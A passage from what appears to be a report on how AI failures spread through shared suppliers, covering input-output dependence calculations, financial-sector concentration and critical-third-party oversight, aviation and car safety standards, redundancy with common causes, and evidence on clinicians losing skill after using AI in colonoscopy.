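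The bank is still responsible. The PRA holds a firm to its tolerances even when a supplier causes the breach, and the FCA expects it to understand the technology behind a supplier's service well enough to find weaknesses. Shelby hopes that the Bank of England's work on dividing responsibility between AI suppliers and their customers will settle who has to monitor what. Until then, the bank could ask for a contract that guarantees notice of new versions and a way to run its own tests. If the supplier refuses, the bank can still recheck the model's decisions, though it won't know that some were wrong until a card's owner reports the theft.

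## How far can one AI failure spread?

A bank can map everything its card service depends on and still not know how many other banks use the same model. If the model stops working, a customer with a blocked card may be unable to use her second card, from another bank, either. Shops then lose sales, including those that use no AI.

The failure reaches the other bank because both banks use the same supplier, and it reaches the shops because they depend on the banks. An assessor needs to know how much one service relies on another to trace the failure to the shops. Finding the other banks requires knowing who buys from whom, and companies often keep that information private.

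### From one service to the next

The inoperability input-output model estimates how a loss travels between services that depend on each other. Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues developed it in the early 2000s from the economist Wassily Leontief's tables of what each industry buys from the others. Inoperability is the share of its normal function that a service has lost, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (stopped). The model is a single equation:

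`q = A*q + c*`

Here q lists the final loss of each service, and c* lists the losses from outside, such as a breakdown at an AI supplier. Each entry in the dependence table A* gives the share of its function one service would lose if another stopped completely.

Suppose an AI supplier loses 40% of its function. Payments depend on the supplier at 0.5 and on retail at 0.2, since payment companies have less to process when shops sell less. Retail depends on the supplier at 0.1 and on payments at 0.6. (The figures are invented, and the supplier depends on neither.) Then

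payments' loss = 0.5 × 40% + 0.2 × retail's loss

retail's loss = 0.1 × 40% + 0.6 × payments' loss.

Substituting the second line into the first gives a payments loss of 20.8% plus 0.12 times that same loss, so payments loses 20.8% ÷ 0.88 = 23.6%. Retail then loses 4% + 0.6 × 23.6% = 18.2%.

Only 4 points of retail's 18.2-point loss come directly from the AI supplier, and the rest comes through payments. A shop that listed its own AI might find a stock forecasting tool and correctly rate it as minor, but the shop would still lose nearly a fifth of its business if the supplier failed.

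The same equation can compare remedies.

| Change | Payments lose | Retail loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 18.2% |
| Retail stops using the supplier | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| Payments halve their dependence on the supplier | 12.3% | 11.4% |

Retailers would gain more from a better fallback at the payment companies than from giving up AI themselves. But the payment companies decide what to spend on that fallback, and they have little reason to count a shop's lost sales. Bengio and colleagues see this as a general problem, because the benefits of resilience are so widely spread that each organisation tends to invest too little in it.

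### Weaknesses of the equation

The results look more precise than they are. The equation assumes that effects are proportional, so losing 40% of the supplier does twice as much damage as losing 20%. Real services often have some spare capacity and then suddenly run out of it. Payment companies might cope with a 20% loss at three in the morning without anyone noticing, but the same loss at noon could cause queues at every till. The equation also treats dependence as fixed, although shoppers may switch to cash and banks may relax their checks.

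The model also leaves out time, which a later version adds by letting each service move only part of the way towards its predicted loss in each period. If payments and retail each move a quarter of the way per hour, they have lost only 5% and 1% after the first hour, so a supplier that recovers quickly does little harm.

The dependence figures are the hardest to get right. Analysts usually derive them from national accounts, which record how much industries spend on each other's products. Spending is a poor guide to dependence on AI, because a payment company might spend 1% of its budget on a fraud model that has to approve every transaction. An assessor would do better to ask the payment companies what they could still do without the supplier. If their answers imply a dependence between 0.3 and 0.7, retail would lose between 12.7% and 23.6%.

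An average may not show who is harmed most. A retail loss of 18.2% could mean that every shop loses that share of its sales, or that nearly one shop in five can't sell anything. The second case is much worse for a town if its only pharmacy is one of the shops that can't sell.

For AI, the most serious omission is probably silent degradation. A model that approves fraudulent payments at full speed has an inoperability of zero. An assessor could count only correct decisions when measuring function, but the damage would still spread differently than in an outage. Shops would make their sales as usual and discover weeks later that the money had gone back to the real cardholders.

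Assessors can still use the equation to find an indirect route that nobody had considered, and to check whether a remedy remains better than the others when the dependence figures change. They can't use it to find out which services will fail at the same time, because they have to enter those losses in c* beforehand.

### Many services with the same model

Services that share a supplier can fail together even if they don't depend on each other. Suppose 50 towns each use an AI forecast of water demand, and each forecast has a 2% chance of going badly wrong in a given summer. On average, one town runs dry each summer. The region owns enough water tankers to supply four towns.

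If the towns use unrelated models, five or more of them will run dry in the same summer about once in 300 years. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, all 50 will run dry together about once in 50 years. In both cases, an average of one town runs dry each summer. An assessor in any single town would find a 2% chance of running dry each summer in either case, and might reasonably plan to borrow tankers from the neighbours.

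Shared errors also matter for individuals. If ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their errors are unrelated, almost everyone can get a loan somewhere. If all ten use the same model, they turn away the same people, and one good applicant in ten can't borrow from any of them. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so assessing a single lender would not reveal the difference.

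### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying from different developers would solve this problem if their models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) by comparing more than 350 language models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

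Some of this agreement is harmless, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, shared more of their errors. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Newer models have since replaced those studied, but the pattern gives no reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes.

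An organisation also needs to know how often two models are wrong at the same time, which the 60% figure doesn't measure. Suppose a bank uses one model to sort 10,000 complaints into four types and another to check the results. Each is wrong 5% of the time, so the first model makes 500 mistakes. If the errors were unrelated, the second model would misjudge 25 of those 500 and agree with the wrong answer in about eight. If both models tend to fail on the same complaints, the second might misjudge 200 of them. At 60% agreement on the wrong answer, it would confirm 120 mistakes. The bank can find out how much the errors overlap by running both models on a few thousand complaints that staff have already sorted.

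AI systems can also cause trouble together when none has made an obvious mistake. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs that never communicated kept reacting to each other's moves, which could gradually become price manipulation. Programs that buy and sell on similar signals could also make market swings larger. This danger is limited for now, because fewer than a tenth of UK financial firms in a recent survey expected to let AI agents carry out trades within a year.

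### Concentration in finance

That survey, which the Bank of England and the FCA run every two years, is the best evidence on how far one country's firms share AI suppliers. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that in 2026 outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Across all systems, the outside share rose from 17% in 2022 to 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026.

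These shares understate the growth in numbers. Highly material systems fell from 16% of the total to about 7%, but there were more of them than two years earlier. The total must therefore have more than doubled, and the number of highly material systems from outside suppliers must have grown by at least half.

Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), the top three in the 2024 survey accounted for 73% of cloud providers, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. The two cloud figures may not be strictly comparable. The 2024 figures suggest that firms had spread their models across more suppliers than their computing. This spread gives less protection than it seems to, because two model developers that rent computers from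 the same cloud company can fail at the same time.

These percentages also don't show how much of UK finance would stop if one supplier failed. They count relationships, so a small trial could count as much as a payment system, and a bank that uses one cloud only as a backup for another would add to the count for both. About 100 firms completed the survey, and they reported on themselves.

The firms might not know either. Only 24% said they had deep knowledge of the AI they buy, compared with 77% for the AI they build, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Critical outside dependencies were a high or severe concern for 40% of the firms, rising to 63% when they looked ahead one to three years.

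In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the committee that watches for risks to the whole financial system concluded that advances in AI are deepening the connections between firms through common technologies and providers. The committee also said that investors are financing the growth of AI in increasingly complex, circular and opaque ways, which makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another. A map of shared technology would miss these financial connections. For example, a bank could have lent money to the company that runs its fraud model. If that company ran out of cash, the bank might lose the loan and the model at the same time.

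The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities from the world's largest economies, reached similar conclusions. Its report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identified dependence on a few outside suppliers as one of the main AI-related weaknesses, along with the risk that firms using similar models will act alike in markets. The board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these weaknesses and lacked comparable data. The reports identify ways a crisis could spread, but they are not evidence that an AI failure has yet caused one.

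### Which suppliers do regulators oversee?

The UK Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. In July 2026 it designated the businesses that sell cloud services for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

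None of the nine is mainly an AI developer, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are outside the regime. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system. Designating Google's cloud business does not automatically bring every model it sells under oversight.

Oversight under the regime is also limited to the resilience of the services a company provides to UK financial firms, and designation does not amount to authorisation, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. Banks keep their existing duties, while the regulators look at dangers that no single bank can see. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* that suppliers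 embedded in many institutions can create "new forms of systemic risk".

Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical to the financial system by the end of 2026. The Treasury has designated cloud companies, but work on AI developers is at an earlier stage. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says that members of its AI Consortium, a forum for regulators and industry, are studying concentration risks, including those posed by outside model providers.

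The EU has a similar regime under DORA. It had designated 19 technology suppliers by the time the UK designated its first four, Linklaters reports. The list European supervisors published in November 2025 includes cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. The supervisors must update the list every year, so this may change.

The UK government could reasonably leave AI developers out for now, because it wants to keep the number of designations small and a bank may find it easier to change models than to move all its systems to a different cloud. But overseeing cloud providers would not prevent a bad update to a popular model from reaching its customers through whichever cloud they used.

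Better information could settle part of this argument. From 2027, UK financial firms will have to give regulators more detail about the outside companies they rely on. Regulators could then see when dozens of banks unknowingly rely on the same AI developer, provided the reports also name the developers of models built into other companies' software.

### AI and the infrastructure it runs on

AI suppliers also depend on services that are beginning to depend on them. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026) describes AI as becoming essential to running the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI in turn needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications.

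The input-output equation shows when such a loop matters. Suppose a storm cuts the grid's function by 10%, and AI suppliers depend on electricity with a coefficient of 0.8. If the grid's coefficient of dependence on AI is only 0.1, the loop raises the grid's loss from 10% to 10.9%, a barely noticeable change. If that coefficient is 0.5, the loss rises to 16.7%.

A loop can also delay recovery, an effect the basic equation does not include. If engineers need an AI tool to restart the grid, and the data centre that runs the tool needs electricity from the grid, neither can start first. Backup generators can break the deadlock, but someone has to know how long the fuel will last and whether the phone lines to the data centre will still work.

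Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with that period but argue that the stakes are higher now, partly because AI is expected to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people who could step in or reverse course. They therefore urge operators and governments to add resilience while they are still building, before it becomes too expensive or impractical. The grid example supports acting early, because at a dependence of 0.1 the operator can still change its plans cheaply, although the loop does so little harm at that point that nobody feels pressure to.

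Their contrast between sectors is less convincing. They write that a model failure at a bank might send someone an unneeded fraud alert, whereas a failure at a utility might cut off power or water. That is fair for one bank, but it understates what would happen if the same model blocked cards at many banks at once.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called in August 2026 for the US government to designate the AI sector, including data centres and specialised hardware, as critical infrastructure, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The group argues that one attack on the companies and equipment behind AI could have cascading effects across several industries. Designation would give the sector access to federal help with security, though agencies might disagree about who should lead. In *From Code to Concrete*,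 Kolasky calls more specifically for mapping and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible. He observes that recent technology disruptions showed how poorly people understand the possible consequences of a failure.

### Measuring a society's capacity to cope

Some failures will spread whatever regulators do, so how well a country could cope also matters. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging this with three groups of indicators, which are measurable facts that stand in for something harder to measure. Its examples concern people who use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons, but an assessor could choose other indicators for AI failures, such as the invented ones in the last column of the table.

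| Capacity | Meaning | Example for cyberattacks | Possible indicator for AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | How much the country relies on digital services | Share of hospitals whose AI runs on the same cloud |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock | Number of cybersecurity professionals | Share of hospitals that worked a shift without AI in the past year |
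| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce or prepare for the risk over the longer term | Security standards across sectors | Whether essential services must tell a regulator which AI they rely on |

Vulnerability and the ability to cope overlap. A hospital with too few nurses, for example, is vulnerable before an outage and copes badly during it. Gandhi and colleagues considered removing the overlap by defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did not respond, but decided this would be too hard to measure.

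They tried the framework on Australia with public data, but gave the country no overall score. They identified several possible improvements, such as larger stockpiles for health emergencies, screening of purchases that could be used in chemical or biological attacks, and better cybersecurity across government. Without a defined ideal or scores for other countries, however, they could not tell whether Australia's results were good enough. Many of their sources were international rankings, which only compare a country with others that may also be unprepared.

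Indicators are most useful for finding obvious gaps that need no formula to identify, such as a country where no hospital has practised working without its AI. Changes in an indicator can also be informative if officials collect it the same way each year. The framework itself describes only one moment, so a country could look well prepared the year before its hospitals stop training staff to work by hand.

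Indicators are much weaker at showing how a failure would spread. Two countries get the same result if 90% of hospitals in each have practised working without AI. But patients can go elsewhere if the other 10% are scattered and use different suppliers, and may not be able to if those hospitals are all in one city and share a supplier. A proxy can mislead in a similar way. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating the number of cybersecurity professionals from the number of GitHub users, but many of those users are programmers who have never dealt with an attack.

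There is also little evidence about which measures should count toward a resilience score. Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts uneven and largely untested. They consider cyber incident response plans relatively mature and tools for detecting AI-made content still at an early stage. They found especially little evidence on how AI interacts with financial, educational and healthcare systems, where unexpected failures may occur. A country could therefore improve its score by adopting every listed measure without anyone knowing whether it was safer.

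Funding to study how far an AI failure can spread has been limited. The UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for projects to safeguard societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is much larger than the UK grants, but it also covers other causes.

### Measuring what companies contribute

A country's vulnerability depends partly on the companies that sell AI there. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how a company's decisions about AI agents make society more or less resilient. This reverses the framework of Gandhi and colleagues, which assesses a society so that a company can judge the risk of releasing AI into it.

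They count the reach of a company's products as adding to vulnerability, because more people are exposed to a failure and customers' dependence becomes a background condition for the next one. A company adds to coping capacity by giving customers tools to notice a failure and helping them deal with it. It adds to adaptive capacity by, for example, restricting use in critical areas, searching for weaknesses, or publishing what went wrong so others can learn from it.

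Including a supplier's reach in the rating accounts for concentration, which most tests of a single AI system leave out. But it also means that a supplier becomes a larger source of vulnerability as it sells a good product to more hospitals, even if each hospital is safer than before. The rating is fairer if assessors treat reach as a reason to expect more of the supplier's other two capacities, not as a fault.

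Simons and colleagues acknowledge that talk of resilience can shift responsibility onto people who are told to adjust to whatever companies release. Rating companies partly answers that objection, since the ratings cover what a supplier has done to make failures easier to survive. They tried their indicators on Microsoft's public documents. These are easy to check and allow comparisons between companies, but they mainly show what a company has promised or described. Microsoft had safeguards for containing regional problems before its worldwide outage in November 2026, and an assessor who read about them a month earlier could not have known they would fail.

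## How do impact findings shape resilience measures?

Makers of aircraft and cars first judge how much harm a failure could do, and that judgement determines how much protection the design must have. Most organisations that use AI instead decide for themselves how strong their safeguards should be.

### Aviation's failure categories

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures into five categories by the severity of their effects. Failures with worse effects must be rarer.

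| Category | Effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

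The last figure comes from division. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the goal for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute only a hundredth of that rate. An aircraft with 1,000 such failures, all just within the limit, would have ten times as many accidents as intended.

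The FAA also requires, with rare exceptions, that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophic one, however unlikely that single failure is. It counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent, so if two flight computers failed because they ran the same faulty program, that would count as one failure. A hospital or a bank could apply this rule without knowing how often its AI fails, by looking for any point where one wrong output could by itself kill or ruin someone.

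The categories also determine how much work the maker has to do. A minor failure needs little more than a review of the design, while a catastrophic one normally needs a detailed analysis that combines calculation with engineering judgement. Meeting the numerical limit does not by itself satisfy the regulator.

### Safety levels for cars

The car industry's standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, sets safety levels from three ratings. Severity runs from 1 (light injuries) to 3 (probably fatal). Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from 1 to 3, where 3 means that fewer than nine in ten drivers could prevent the accident.

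Engineers look up the result in a table, but adding the three ratings gives the same answer. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

For a steering assistant that could swerve out of its lane on a motorway, the severity is 3 and the exposure is 4. If drivers keep their hands on the wheel, engineers might rate controllability at 2, which gives level C. If the maker then lets drivers take their hands off, they are less able to correct the same software fault, so controllability becomes 3 and the level rises to D.

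None of the three ratings measures how likely the software is to fail. Engineers can therefore set the level early, and the level determines how strictly they design, review and test. For random hardware faults, level D also has a numerical target of less than about one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The standard sets no such target for software mistakes, because a mistake causes a failure every time the conditions that trigger it occur.

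### Why AI can't easily meet such targets

Testing alone can't show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. To be 95% confident, an aircraft maker would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to collect them.

With hardware, engineers avoid the problem by combining parts. If two independent parts each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Each part then needs only about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure. With complex software, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and relies on development assurance. Engineers write down the software's requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This work has to be more rigorous when a failure would be more severe.

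Machine learning undermines that method because nobody writes down the model's behaviour in advance. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, explains that such a system's performance depends heavily on its data, that requirements may not fully describe its behaviour, and that a change in operating conditions or a model update can affect it. *SoK* (2026), a study of how laboratories evaluate security products, describes the same difficulty for testers, who normally check a product against a list of claims, one at a time. No such list exists for a learned component, and *SoK* concludes that it isn't clear what a requirement for one should specify.

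Regulators and standards bodies ask for other kinds of evidence. EASA asks developers to define where and how a system will operate, explain how they chose and labelled the data, test the system in unusual conditions, and monitor it after launch. The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently checks its output.

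These rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In June 2026, it opened a ten-week consultation on its latest guidance, which extends to systems that act with little or no human involvement.

Another approach is to add simpler safeguards around the AI. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that covers the use of conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. For example, a model could choose a machine's speed while a separate device cuts the power if the speed exceeds a fixed limit. The machine's safety would then depend mainly on the device, which engineers can test with established methods.

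This works only if engineers can say what a dangerous output looks like, which they often can even when the system is complicated. The FAA gives the example of software that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its code may be complex, but its failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and missing predictions.

When developers have numbers for only part of a system, they can combine them with reasoning about the rest. According to *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how well learned components perform, this is already normal in industry, where complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required. Developers first run the component in shadow mode, where it processes real situations without controlling anything. They then keep a separate record for each kind of situation, including their remaining uncertainty.

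*CUBICS* uses subjective logic, a form of arithmetic that separates belief from uncertainty. In its usual version, 98 correct results out of 98 in daylight give a belief of 0.98 that the component works and an uncertainty of 0.02. Eight out of eight in fog give 0.8 and 0.2. Both records are perfect, but the developer knows much less about fog and could keep the component switched off there until there is more evidence. Neither record comes close to demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion, so the protection has to come largely from what surrounds the AI.

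### Matching the measure to the harm

The protection an organisation needs depends on the kind of harm its assessment found. Suppose the water company with the demand forecaster also uses an AI model to decide how much chlorine to add to the town's water.

| Finding | Measure | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is faster than people can react | Automatic safe state | A valve closes if the chlorine passes a fixed limit |
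| Wrong answers look normal | Independent checks on the output | A sensor that the model doesn't use, plus laboratory samples |
| A long outage would do serious harm | Staffed fallback | Operators who can set the dose by hand |
| Others rely on the same supplier | Diversity | A simple dosing formula that needs neither the model nor its cloud |
| Nobody could undo the harm | Limits on what the AI may do, or no AI | A scientist decides when to tell the town its water is safe |

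An overdose could reach the nearest homes before anyone reads an alarm, so the valve has to close automatically. Closing it is safe, but the town then depends on its storage tank, which might last eight hours. Operators have until it runs out to start dosing by hand.

Sharma and Pursiainen decide how closely people should supervise AI in essential services by considering how quickly it must act and how much harm a mistake could cause. On an electricity grid, AI may balance the load without approval if other safeguards keep it safe, because people can't act within milliseconds. But a person should approve each step of restoring power after a failure, because a mistake could cause major harm and there is usually time to do so.

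Too little chlorine is harder to notice than too much. The company needs a second sensor, but that sensor can also fail without anyone noticing. The FAA has a rule for hidden failures that would be dangerous in combination with another fault. If an aircraft maker can't eliminate such a failure, it multiplies how often the failure arises by how long it can go unnoticed, and the result should normally be at most 1 in 1,000. If the second sensor gets stuck about once every two years, or 17,520 hours, staff would have to test it every 17.5 hours to meet that limit. Weekly tests would give a result nearly ten times too high. A waterworks doesn't have to meet the FAA's limit, but it could use the same calculation to see how much protection more frequent tests would add.

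A neighbouring waterworks could send water in an emergency, but not if the same dosing model has failed there too. A second AI model might help, but a simple formula based on water flow would share fewer of the first model's weaknesses. The formula would waste some chlorine, which is acceptable for a few days.

After contamination, somebody has to decide when people can drink from the tap again. Telling them too early would make people ill, while a few hours' delay does little harm, so the model should have no means of sending the all-clear. The assessment could also conclude that the company shouldn't use the model for dosing at all. If the works had no tank and the water reached homes within minutes, closing a valve would cut off the town's supply, and the old formula might be the better choice.

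Most services will need several of these measures. The FAA lists eleven design techniques, including backup systems, physical separation, warnings and safety margins, and advises that using only one is seldom adequate.

### Two channels and a common cause

Organisations often respond to a serious finding by adding a second channel, meaning another way to do the same job. If each channel is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at the same time only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

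Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a common cause, such as a power cut or a bad update that both receive. These disable both channels 0.1% of the time. The other failures are independent, and each channel has them 0.9% of the time, so they coincide 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of the time. The total is

0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%.

The service is now down for about nine and a half hours a year, nearly eleven times as long. A second channel still helps a great deal, but almost all the remaining failures come from the shared cause, which determines what the organisation should do next.

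| Arrangement | All channels down together |
|---|---|
| Two channels, independent | 0.01% |
| Two channels, a tenth of failures shared | 0.11% |
| Three channels, a tenth of failures shared | 0.10% |
| Two channels that each fail half as often, a tenth shared | 0.05% |
| Two channels, a hundredth of failures shared | 0.02% |

Separating the two existing channels, for example by moving one to a different cloud provider, helps far more here than adding a third, which would provide almost no extra protection. The same arithmetic applies to the aircraft parts that each fail once in 32,000 hours. If they shared a tenth of their failures, both would fail together about once in 320,000 hours instead of once in a billion.

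AI models can share a large fraction of their errors, as Kim and colleagues' comparison of language models suggests, and measuring that fraction requires many cases. Two models that are each wrong 1% of the time would fail together about once in 10,000 cases if their errors were independent, and about 11 times if a tenth of their errors were shared.

The calculation also holds only if one working channel is enough, which is true for outages but not for wrong answers. If two models disagree, the organisation knows that at least one is wrong but not which. It might stop and call a person whenever they disagree, which would happen about 1.8% of the time in the example with shared failures. Both models would still be wrong together in 0.11% of cases, and if they made the same mistake, there would be no warning.

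### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

For many services, the second channel is a person. Shelby argues that a fallback is not a control if an organisation has documented it but not resourced it. People count as a control only if they are on duty, can still do the job without the AI, and practise often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise, he calls the fallback "fictional" and the AI belongs among the irreducible systems in his matrix, whatever the organisation's register shows.

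The argument is persuasive because any of those conditions can lapse while the documents, such as a department's answers to Canada's questionnaire, stay the same. Shelby wants firms that discover a fallback exists only on paper to treat this as a serious finding in its own right.

Aviation has a more detailed version of this test. If a safety analysis relies on the crew to deal with a failure, the FAA expects the maker to verify that the aircraft gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they have a reasonable chance of completing the right action in time. The FAA doesn't consider calculating the probability of a crew error feasible. Instead, if the crew can't reliably do what the analysis assumes, the maker has to change the task or the system. That is stricter than the ambulance service's fault tree, which could simply include a high rate of missed errors.

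### What happened to colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). After that, whether an examination used AI depended on its date. In their main analysis, the researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

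Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop was likely between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In an outage affecting 1,000 examinations, a six-point drop would mean 60 more patients going home with no adenoma found.

There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused all of this. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the result. One is workload, which rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI, and the study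 did not record how long they spent looking.

The drop was largest at the two clinics that started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway. Among the five female doctors the rate fell by 15.1 points, but among the 14 male doctors it fell by only 2.9, which could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate before they had any AI, although that difference could also be due to chance. If the AI helped at all, something else must have lowered the rate. The cause might have been lost skill, which would affect the doctors even with the AI on, but it might equally have been the workload or a change in the patients.

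### A trial in Norway

A larger study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

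| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After the AI was gone, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. However, the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the likely range for the rate is roughly 23% to 31%, which overlaps with the Polish result.

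The two studies also tested different situations. In Poland, doctors used AI on some days and worked without it on others. In Norway, the AI had been permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people stop using the AI. If so, the Polish study is the better guide to an outage, because an outage happens while people are used to having help.

Other evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of doctors losing skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but they reviewed past records for only six doctors. The Polish researchers described their own work as hypothesis-generating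 in a reply to published letters about it.

A hospital has to plan its fallback before it's settled whether working with AI erodes staff skills. It can directly measure how well staff manage without the AI now, and shouldn't assume that they have lost their skills or rely on figures from before the AI arrived.

### Switching the AI off on purpose

In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in a simulator. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. They don't think it is necessarily harmful for doctors to practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, because this frees doctors to pay more attention to other things. They consider it unsafe when the hospital fails to preserve the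 skills it would need if the tool were missing or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic sessions without AI for trainees. Neither letter reports on a tested programme.

This kind of exercise can answer two questions that need very different amounts of data. The first is whether the service can continue without the AI. A clinic could find out in one morning by switching the AI off without warning and recording how long staff take to notice, whether they know what to do, and how many patients they see. It should choose a quiet day, tell a supervisor, and decide beforehand what would make it switch the AI back on. Later exercises can last longer and include a night or a busy period.

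The second question is whether the work is as good as it used to be, which a clinic can't find out in one morning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 examinations without AI and the same number from before for comparison. If it did 20 examinations a day and switched the AI off on one day in ten, collecting the 820 would take 410 working days. Several clinics could pool their results, which would be easy to organise with the Polish system of turning the AI on and off automatically by date.

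Switching off a useful tool can also harm patients. An analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. This means that doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients for every 100 examined without AI. Studies of everyday practice have often found no benefit, so the harm may be much smaller. Testing doctors on recorded examinations in a simulator avoids this harm, but they may look more carefully than usual if they know they are being tested.

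### The AI Act's robustness duty

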